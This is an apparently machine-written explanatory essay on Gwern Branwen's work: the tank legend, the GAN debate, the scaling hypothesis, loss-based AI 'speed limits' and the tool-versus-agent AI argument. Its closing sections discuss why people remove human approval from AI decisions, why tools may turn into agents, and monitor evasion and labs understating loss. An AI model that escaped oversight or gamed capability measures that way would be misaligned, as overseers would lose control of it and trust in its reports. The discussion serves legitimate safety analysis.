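# Gwern.net: Gwern Branwen's essays on scaling, AI risk and machine learning history

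## What is Gwern.net, and how does it record the history of machine learning?

Gwern.net is the personal website of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and researcher. He writes about AI, psychology and statistics, and says his best-known subjects include AI scaling, neural networks that produce poetry and anime pictures, darknet markets, and Bitcoin. The site went online in October 2010, though its file repository dates from September 2008. Before that he wrote for Wikipedia, and in the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), a long conversation with the podcaster, he said that editing it had taught him more than school or college did. By November 2022 the site had more than 4.38 million words, including documents he had transcribed.

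Many of the essays are deliberately never quite finished. Branwen explains in *About This Website* that most blog posts reach a few people on one weekday and are then forgotten, whereas he wanted "Long Content", pages he could go on improving for decades. To avoid procrastinating, he keeps perpetual drafts and tweaks them. Each page has a status tag, a confidence tag on a scale from "certain" down to "impossible", and a score from 0 to 10 for the importance of the topic. Links open popups with annotations, and in his annual newsletter, *2019 News* (2019), he was especially pleased with this feature. A script adjusts old dollar amounts for inflation.

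He also wanted his pages to gain value with age, and one way he pursued this was to include predictions and grade them later. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he forecast that the big technology companies would be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. After ChatGPT came out, he added a note in square brackets: "This was the most important wrong prediction." He excuses the error on the grounds that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw the chatbot's popularity. That assessment is his own, but the page also links to a third party's evaluation from October 2024.

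Constant revision makes the site harder to use as a historical record. Branwen wrote his best-known essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in 2020, but its main text cites a paper from 2021 with no bracket to mark the later addition. He keeps the revision history in git, a version-control system, but a reader who only opens the page can't always tell which views he held in 2020 and which he added later.

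Branwen also maintains archives alongside his essays. GreaterWrong's *Scaling Laws* index dates his announcement of r/mlscaling, a Reddit forum for research on very large models, to 30 October 2020. His page on the *ML Scaling Subreddit* compares such work to high-energy physics because it requires large investments and consortia. A year later, in *My ML Scaling bibliography*, gwern (2021) explained that some people might prefer something more compact than "an endlessly growing subreddit". The bibliography, *Machine Learning Scaling*, includes terse verdicts on some papers, such as "wrong, but why?" for a 2016 paper with a negative result on scaling. Tag directories, such as the *‘AI scaling’ directory*, gather his own pieces on a subject. These archives are useful for finding neglected results, such as the 2017 paper in which the Chinese company Baidu measured how predictably networks improve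 with size. But Branwen chose the bibliography's papers because they show smooth scaling, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating how often scaling disappoints.

### The terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its parameters are the numbers on those connections, and training repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. For text, loss is average surprise. A model that guesses blindly among the 256 possible values of a byte has a loss of 8 bits per byte, and every regularity it learns lowers the loss. Compute is the amount of calculation training takes. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion calculations per second for a day.

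Pretraining means training a model to predict a large body of raw data before any specialised training. In reinforcement learning, a system instead acts, receives rewards, and learns which actions earn them. OpenAI pretrained GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (May 2020) to predict the next fragment of Internet text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. Its surprising ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt led Branwen to write *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in which he argued that simply making such models larger would make them much more capable.

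### The tank that learned the weather

One of his longest-running investigations, which the site's *‘NN’ directory* dates to 2011, concerns a cautionary tale that lecturers tell students. In the story, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network works perfectly, even on photographs the researchers had kept back, but it fails on a new batch. Somebody then notices that it had learned to recognize the weather, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures without tanks on sunny days.

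Branwen and several others looked for a primary source for the tank story for more than five years, but found only secondary sources that cited one another. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he therefore collected the versions and traced them backwards by decade. They differ on most details. In a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks were photographed on a sunny day, while in a 2008 version by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the day was cloudy. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, attributed the error to two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In other versions, the network detects the time of day or distinguishes real tanks from plywood cutouts. One man had heard a version about pigeons in 1984. A 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story in Desert Storm, with the network controlling robot tanks that started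 "firing like crazy" in hazy weather.

The earliest printed source found for the tank story is Dreyfus. He seems to have told it in a BBC series in November 1991. The 1992 article still called it a "legend", a word he dropped from his book of the same year. Jeff Kaufman searched separately in *Detecting Tanks* and thought he had found the original study in the final report on an image collection, but he had to reject that explanation because of the 1992 article.

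Branwen found two pieces of evidence about the story's origins in the 1960s, before Dreyfus told it. The first is the work of Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall at the electronics firm Philco-Ford, who built an early layered classifier and tried it on tanks in aerial photographs. It did well enough that the Army classified the final reports. Their 1964 paper mentions no failure, and a report on the preliminary work describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness. The second is a 2013 email to Yudkowsky in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, half a century earlier, about a network that could detect tanks. After the talk, Fredkin had suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen infers that the talk was Kanal and Randall's, that listeners repeated Fredkin's remark until people took the possible flaw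 for a real one, that secrecy prevented a rebuttal, and that Dreyfus then established the story in print.

Branwen's case against the failure having happened is convincing, since nobody has produced a name, a date or a report for it after decades of retelling. The account of the story's origin is much weaker. Fredkin did not name the speaker, and he remembered a "random net" that somebody had trained, whereas Kanal wrote that his team set its weights by statistical methods rather than iterative training. Branwen also calls Fredkin's remark a question, but Fredkin recalled saying it was "obvious" that one picture came from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one. If Fredkin was right, the flawed photographs did exist, but there is still no proof that they fooled the network.

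Branwen argues that the tank legend exaggerates a real problem, dataset bias. Modern training methods vary the brightness of images at random and often start from a network that has already seen a million varied pictures, so this particular mistake is now unlikely. He would rather people worried about systems that pursue a wrong goal competently. His own list of real cases slightly weakens the claim that such mistakes are unlikely. Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the classifier learned to read the bubbles, which differed from day to day, nearly the same mistake as in the tank story. A map of the pixels the network relied on exposed the error, which supports Branwen's faith in modern diagnostics more than his view that the problem is rare. He also reports an experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros (2011), in which a classifier's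 accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36% on another collection of photographs, because it had also learned a fair amount about the original collection.

### How a method falls out of fashion

The 2022 essay on GANs disputes a more recent belief, that GANs were too unstable to train on large, varied datasets. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014. By 2022, diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it in steps, had taken over image generation, and the usual explanation was that GANs were too unstable.

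In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, Branwen calls this explanation false. His main evidence is BigGAN, a 2018 model by Andrew Brock and colleagues. Researchers often cite it as an example of instability, but Brock saw no divergence when he trained a larger version on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. Branwen also cites Tensorfork, an informal group he belonged to. In 2020 it pooled all its datasets, about 110 million images, and trained two kinds of GAN on them, neither of which collapsed. Branwen attributes the abandonment of GANs to accident and fashion. When he asked Brock why so little had followed BigGAN, Brock said his interests had moved elsewhere.

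Brock's answer is the best historical evidence in the essay, since it comes from the person who made the decision. The rest of the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. One of Tensorfork's two models stayed stable but produced little more than suggestive blobs. The other had a software bug and never got near the end of its training. Stability at scale doesn't show how much image quality a GAN gains per unit of compute, and Branwen concedes that nobody had published a scaling law for any GAN. The claim that diffusion scales better is therefore unproven, as he says, but it could still be true. In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow gives a simpler reason for the move away from GANs, which is that other ideas worked without a second network to train inside the loop. Not everyone abandoned the method for good. The newsletter Turing Post wrote its overview of GANs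 in response to a later paper, "The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!"

BigGAN attracted Branwen because it fit a pattern he had already described in *2019 News*. He wrote that the theme of that year was scaling, as GPT-2, the image generator StyleGAN, and the game-playing systems AlphaStar and MuZero had all improved with larger models, more data and more compute. He thought it was no accident that the most discussed editorial of the year was "The Bitter Lesson", in which the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods fed with computation beat methods built on human insight. Branwen added that every year it looked more likely that very many simple units, trained for long enough on varied tasks, would reach general intelligence. He wrote this before GPT-3 appeared.

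The newsletter's retrospective on the 2010s, "What Progress?", is also an intellectual autobiography of the decade in which Branwen changed his mind about AI. He told Patel that he had read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and dismissed their case as magical thinking, because he couldn't see how buying computers would produce the right algorithms. He came round after watching datasets and models grow for most of a decade.

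### Why deep learning arrived when it did

In 1998, Moravec argued that AI had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because its computers were too weak. He predicted that supercomputers would be powerful enough first, but that their owners would reserve them for prestigious work such as physics simulations, so AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was powerful enough. He expected affordable machines to reach a level between lizard and mouse in the 2010s and to match humans in the 2020s.

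Branwen compares this with what happened. In 2012 a graduate student used two consumer graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier whose success usually marks the start of the deep learning boom. The cards had launched at $500 each, and Branwen puts the whole computer at perhaps $1,500. By the site's own inflation script, that is within 3% of Moravec's $1,000 in 1998 money. Branwen calls the unused power in the meantime a hardware overhang, meaning computing capacity that exists but that nobody has applied to AI. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers ought to be showing intelligence "any day now", and concluded that something fundamental was missing. Branwen replies that nobody was trying, since no owner would have tied up a supercomputer for years while somebody fiddled with neural networks.

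Branwen tells a good story, but he selects its heroes after the fact. He names Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei as the people who saw it coming. He doesn't count the forecasters who also extrapolated from graphs and were wrong, so it is hard to know how impressed to be. Moravec did give dates and prices 14 years before AlexNet, and Branwen isn't flattering his younger self, since he had rejected the argument. But nobody can check "lizard to mouse" against an image classifier. And GPT-3, which Branwen offers as the next point on the curve, cost about $5 million to train, far more than a $1,000 workstation.

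He also takes the overhang argument too far. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he claims that GPT-3 "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computing resources. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to ten years of full use of the first petaflop supercomputer, IBM's Roadrunner of 2008. Doing this decades ago would have required pooling machines that nobody could have pooled, and most of the Internet text that GPT-3 learned from did not exist then. The argument works far better for AlexNet, which was trained on two gaming cards that were slower than the largest supercomputers of 2000.

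Other accounts give more weight to data, algorithms and software, including one in Branwen's own footnotes. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, remembered trying neural networks as a student at Berkeley around 1981. The first real problem ran overnight, then for another day, and never converged. Branwen estimates that a 2020 graphics processor could do the same arithmetic in under a millisecond. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* puts Norvig's memory next to that of an earlier researcher, who gave up because he couldn't afford the thousands or millions of neurons he might need. Norvig thought computing power was probably the biggest factor, but in the same answer he also credited ImageNet, the huge labelled image collection assembled by Fei-Fei Li and others, along with a better activation function, better training procedures and dropout, a trick that makes networks more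 robust. He added that in 1981 there was nothing to download, so the students had to write everything themselves. Decades later, Tensorfork also had a software problem, when a single wrongly initialised value held back its BigGAN work until after the group had disbanded.

Branwen told Patel that researchers find good algorithms by trial and error, even if their papers suggest otherwise, and that this takes compute. His example is the residual network, a design that made very deep networks trainable and was widely adopted in 2015. He says somebody had published the idea in 1988 and it worked, but at such a small scale that everyone forgot it. This is a decent argument that the other causes depend on compute, but it doesn't make better methods a mere by-product of it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months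 after 2012. Those savings came from better methods and were separate from any hardware gains. The argument is weakest for data, because more processing power in 1998 would not have labelled ImageNet's photographs or written the web.

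## What does "The Scaling Hypothesis" argue, and how have its forecasts fared?

By early 2020 Branwen had come to favor scaling, but he still expected it to falter soon. Several large language models had disappointed him, and he thought the gains might become too small to justify going much past 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its loss fell just as OpenAI's researchers had forecast from smaller models. It was also crude, with a design from early 2018 and training text that would have fit on a laptop. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that if such a crude system could learn new tasks from a few examples, a skill he calls meta-learning, researchers were far from the limit of the method.

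### Why predicting text might take intelligence

Branwen's explanation starts with memorisation. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so on a small dataset storing them is easier. The Internet contains far too many sums to store. As training goes on, memorising takes more and more room, until the most efficient way to predict the text is to do the arithmetic. He thinks meta-learning arises for the same reason, because a network trained on countless slightly different tasks does better with a general procedure than with a separate trick for each. In one of his examples, video-game agents trained on a few hundred levels learned those levels and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

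He then extends this to everything people write about, an argument he calls the pretraining thesis. Human writing depends on logic, causes and physical facts, so a model that predicts it well enough has to capture those too. He illustrates this with a series of decreasing prediction losses, based loosely on small networks he had watched train, and warns that the figures aren't exact.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model can do |
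|---|---|
| 8 | Guess blindly |
| about 5 | Match the frequencies of letters and spaces |
| 3 to 4 | Spell and punctuate |
| under 3 | Put related words near one another |
| about 2 | Write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Predict text as well as a person |

Harder skills improve a model's predictions by smaller amounts. Branwen imagines a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, where any reader would expect "she". A model that picks the pronoun by coin toss loses one bit on that word, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Failing to account for somebody's death ten sentences later adds far less, under a ten-thousandth of a bit by his estimate. He concludes that a model needs most of what we call intelligence to eliminate the last fractions of a bit.

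This shows that a perfect predictor would have to reason, but not that training will produce one. Branwen admits that the thesis "never struck me as convincing" and felt like a magic trick. Training might need more text than exists, a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or abstraction might need a different design. GPT-3 persuaded him where the theory had not, so his case depends heavily on one model.

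Branwen's boldest conclusion, which he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, is that once researchers have a uniform design that scales, such as the Transformer behind GPT-3, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training ever larger versions on varied data. Under the weak hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent and tune the parts of a mind one at a time, although each part improves with size.

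### The arithmetic

Branwen takes his formula from the GPT-3 paper:

Loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times as much compute gives 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 10%.

He also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss of about 3.3, which looks like a mistake over units. He got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, about 10, which gives the loss in bits. The formula almost certainly gives nats, the usual unit in scaling papers. GPT-2's loss in nats was 2.3, so GPT-3's loss of 1.73 was about a quarter lower. The mistake weakens his own argument. He asks what another 30% fall could bring if a 50% fall brought meta-learning, but on the corrected figures the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by a slightly larger percentage than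 the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

His estimate for human-level prediction is much less reliable. He guesses from a few benchmarks that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, which puts human loss at 0.86 and requires 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He couldn't find a source for the human score on one of those benchmarks. The formula's exponent is so small that a slightly different guess changes the answer greatly. A human loss of 1.0 would take about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute, and 0.75 would take about 38 million times. The formula also sets no minimum loss, so it predicts a loss near zero given enough compute, although nobody could predict every word a stranger will write.

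The 0.86 figure is also on a different scale from the ladder's 0.7. GPT-3 predicts tokens, which average roughly four characters of text, so 1.73 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character. By that measure, GPT-3 had already passed the human level of 0.7 in 2020, when it plainly couldn't do everything a person can do with text. The comparison is crude, since the human figure goes back to Claude Shannon's 1951 guessing experiments, which used different text and gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model that reaches 0.7 has matched human ability.

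Branwen gave two possible dates for a training run using 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute used in the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would happen in 2027. Such a run would cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. If developers waited for the cost to fall to $1 billion, halving every 16 months, it would happen in 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the 3.4-month trend to break.

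It did break, at least at Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is at most about 320 times GPT-3's training compute. These models are still far more capable than GPT-3, so the calculation was a poor guide to how much raw compute progress would need.

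### Would larger models be any smarter?

The most searching criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Nostalgebraist accepts that loss will keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but disagrees about the speed of progress. If the abilities people care about appear only with the last small reductions in loss, reaching them might take a hundred further orders of magnitude of compute, and the pretraining thesis would be true but useless.

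The main reason to expect them sooner was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nost doubted that anybody had measured this properly. Prompting tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the prompt's author has in mind, and larger models get better at both. So some of what looked like meta-learning might only be the model recognizing a familiar task. A fairer test is to train the model briefly on the task itself, which removes any doubt about what it should do. After such training, BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, matched a prompted GPT-3 on most of the tasks where GPT-3's developers compared them. Either prompting badly understated GPT-3's ability, or most of its extra size had improved it very little.

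On this view, larger models would be useful but banal. They would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and their abstract reasoning would achieve little. That forecast failed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The complaint about prompting has held up better, since later training methods got far more out of models than prompts had.

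In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been making networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. For the best use of compute, parameters and text should grow in roughly equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion and took about as much compute to train. This undercuts Branwen's 2020 enthusiasm for going straight to trillions of parameters, but not the principle that loss falls predictably with scale. It also means that large models need more text than developers had assumed, which revives Branwen's worry that there might not be enough.

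Another dispute concerns his expectation that new abilities would arrive suddenly, in something like a phase transition. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 50% to 90% and then to 99%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 59% to 95%, so the score jumps even though the underlying skill improved steadily. This makes the jumps somewhat less mysterious, but most of the practical problem remains, because an answer with one wrong digit is still wrong.

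### How the forecasts turned out

Branwen's biggest forecasting mistake in 2020 was about companies. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money and the chips but lacked the conviction. Five months after GPT-3, he wrote that nobody had come near it. By May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that both labs had made scaling a priority, and the race became obvious after ChatGPT.

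In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, the engineer Sean Goedecke nevertheless credits Branwen with anticipating "the scaling arms-race". That is generous, because although Branwen was right about the technology, in 2020 he wrongly expected OpenAI's rivals to hold back. He did ask whether GPT-3 would start a race towards giant models that handle text, video and robotics and practise thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning, and in 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes."

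The 2022 follow-up made forecasts for the next two years, and Branwen has since graded many of them himself. His prediction about companies avoiding publicity failed, but it still has some relevance because the figures Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November.

Branwen called China "overrated probably", partly because he thought Xi Jinping was wrecking the country's technology industry. He has not added a verdict on this forecast. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since become serious competitors, especially in models that anyone can download. They still trail the American leaders, so "overrated" is defensible as a judgment of China's rank, but the industry was in much better shape than he suggested.

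Chinchilla led him to predict that dense Transformers, which use every parameter for every token, would peak in size with PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters. Outsiders can't fully check this because the leading labs seldom publish their models' sizes. The prediction looks right, though, since many published designs have moved to mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token.

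Branwen's best forecast was a guess about mathematics. He ended a list of possible surprises with "Perhaps math?", because models that could code, combined with tree search and more compute, might bring automated theorem proving close to a phase transition. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its models have begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This took longer than two years, and Branwen considers ChatGPT the biggest surprise.

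The smaller forecasts have had mixed results. Video and music generation arrived much as he expected, and he marks his claim that neural networks would take over spreadsheet-like data as "largely true". He marks his prediction that size alone would stop tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier as "not yet proven". He has not scored his forecast of no major progress in self-driving cars, but Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco by August 2023.

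### Is loss still the right measure?

Branwen used loss to measure intelligence, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar measure as a basis for safety rules. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described modern AI as mostly "training a compressor", or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data. He wanted labs to set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI should get, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

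Pachocki gave up some commercial secrecy to make the case. He put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale of perplexity, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that started producing the mathematical results at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. These figures aren't comparable with Branwen's human level of 0.86, because OpenAI measured them on unseen text from its own codebase, and code is usually more predictable than web pages.

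The same figures also show a weakness in using loss to measure capability. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the gain must have come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering.

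Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper whose scaling curves Branwen reproduced, made this the centre of his reply for Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. His other two concerns are that a lab could make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker, and that a cap would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. He would also track ability after all training,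 skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3's loss was roughly the same as GPT-4o's. The two models are therefore 22 points apart even though they predict text about equally well, so loss alone can't rank models by ability.

Whether this counts against the scaling hypothesis depends on how much one reads into it. Reinforcement learning at scale is still scaling, and Branwen's 2020 list of "ludicrously farfetched schemes" included a large pretrained model at the heart of an agent that learned thousands of tasks by reward. But he also borrowed Yann LeCun's comparison of AI to a cake, in which reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top, and it has turned out to matter much more than that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the growth of the best models'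 scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the use of reinforcement learning increased. In November 2026, on a thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the same blogger who had criticised Branwen observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up about twofold just once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may have started using large-scale reinforcement learning later.

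Defenders of loss can reasonably reply that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, as the maze test would suggest. If so, GPT-4o might already have had much of o3's ability. The published scores can't settle this because they don't separate what a model could already do from what later training taught it.

Pretraining has also started to matter again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the faster fall produced the mathematical breakthroughs, that would be good evidence for Branwen's claim that the last fractions of a bit matter most. However, the labs were improving other parts of training at the same time, and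 the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Even if the curve is right, nobody knows how to use it to predict a model's abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Branwen had similarly answered "I don't know" in 2020 when he asked himself what larger models would learn.

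Branwen has since proposed an amendment to the hypothesis. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) asks why artificial networks are "smart in such stupid ways" while brains are the reverse. He suggests making networks far larger relative to their data and training them at high learning rates, with steps big enough to throw them out of shallow solutions. He hopes this would trigger grokking, a sudden shift from memorising examples to grasping the rule behind them. He gives the idea 10 out of 10 for importance but rates it "unlikely" to be true. One objection, in the LessWrong discussion *Scaling Hypothesis 2*, is that under Chinchilla's formula even unlimited parameters would cut the data a model needs only about tenfold, whereas humans learn with a thousand to a million times less. But that formula describes networks trained in the ordinary way, so it would take an experiment to find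 out whether it also holds for Branwen's method.

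## Why did Gwern expect tool AIs to become agents, and what does the takeover story add?

Before GPT-3, Branwen argued that people would not keep capable AI in an advisory role for long. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One complaint was that its staff assumed any such AI would be an agent, which chooses and carries out actions itself. He thought it could be a tool AI, which gives people information and leaves the actions to them.

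Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the result to a person. He believed programmers could nearly always keep the calculation and leave out the execution. Such a tool would have no reason to deceive anybody, and it could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent later.

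Branwen's essay dates Karnofsky's post to May 2013, but Karnofsky posted it on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, and it has an update from that September. He had already discussed the idea by phone in May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

### The cost of waiting for a human

Branwen's first argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is economic. Anyone who has a human approve each action pays for it in speed. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If the human takes a fraction h of the total time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

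1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speedup can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. If the human takes half the time, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The incentive to remove the human also grows as the machine improves. Suppose the human and the machine each take one second per decision. Once the machine takes only a tenth of a second, the human accounts for 91% of the delay, and removing the human makes the process eleven times faster.

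High-frequency trading is his clearest case. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Branwen isn't surprised, because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people checking trades. He also doubts that human checking helps much. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He later added that the people OpenAI hired to rate its models' answers easily fell for fluent but wrong ones.

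YouTube made the switch when it replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning. The new system could account for how a recommendation changed what the user did afterwards. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. She also said it could lead users "toward a different state", which is what a safety advocate would worry about.

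The economic argument is strong where decisions are fast and numerous, but weaker elsewhere. A driver loses almost nothing by looking at a route before setting off, and faster software won't shorten a drug trial that takes years. People can also oversee an AI without approving every action. A LessWrong commenter who works in high-frequency trading agreed that the industry's programs are among the most autonomous in use, but pointed out that firms tightly restrict what the programs can do. Another replied that trading may be a special case, since it would be much harder to write adequate restrictions for an AI that manages people.

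Karnofsky had anticipated that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't refute Branwen's forecast.

### Does acting make a system smarter?

Branwen's second and more original argument is that a tool can't be as intelligent as an agent, although Karnofsky's plan depends on it. Learning also involves choices, and a system that makes them well learns more from the same resources. Within a single calculation, an attention mechanism selects the parts of the input that matter most, and other designs decide how long to keep working on a hard problem. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to train on. It can also design its own network, request new data or run experiments.

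A system that chooses its own training examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the answer changes from "no" to "yes". With random examples, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to reach an error of ε, or about 100 for an error of 1%. If it can choose each example, it can keep halving the interval and needs only about log₂(1/ε), or seven. Branwen cites a reduction of this size for a toy problem, but real problems are messier.

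AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is his best example. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from those games. Programs that only imitate people also have strange gaps in their play. For example, they can mishandle a ladder, a sequence of forced captures, if it is so bad for one side that no human in the dataset would have played it out.

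Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so agents can do everything tools can do. He requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

Those conditions matter more than the word "trivial" implies, because developers compare systems on a fixed budget, and an agent must use some of its budget to learn when not to act. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more compute to train. He expects them to outperform tool AIs as budgets grow, but the proof is also consistent with the two performing equally well.

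A bigger problem is how broadly he defines agency. If attention is a kind of action, every Transformer is partly an agent, even one that only answers questions. The commenter from the trading industry thought nearly all of Gwern's examples were harmless. Tuning its own hyperparameters, the settings developers usually fix before training, doesn't let a program affect the outside world. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a simulated board, and DeepMind could have used the finished program just to suggest moves. So the intelligence argument is a good case for training systems by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that anyone has to let them act unsupervised afterwards. Karnofsky had also allowed for a tool that reports which data it needs and lets people decide whether to collect it.

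The essay devotes a section to automated design, including programs that search for new network architectures. Branwen later admitted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that architecture search had been "just a waste of compute" compared with enlarging a standard model. His two best-known arguments conflict here, because if a plain predictor improves reliably with size, its design matters less.

A short LessWrong post, *Tools want to become agents*, makes a different argument for the same conclusion. If you ask a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve some goal, the most useful resource available is the tool itself, so the best plan is often to turn it into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that if you ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't send you to Timbuktu. The argument applies only to tools that search through very broad plans, including plans to change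 themselves, and most tools don't need to do that.

### Services and forklifts

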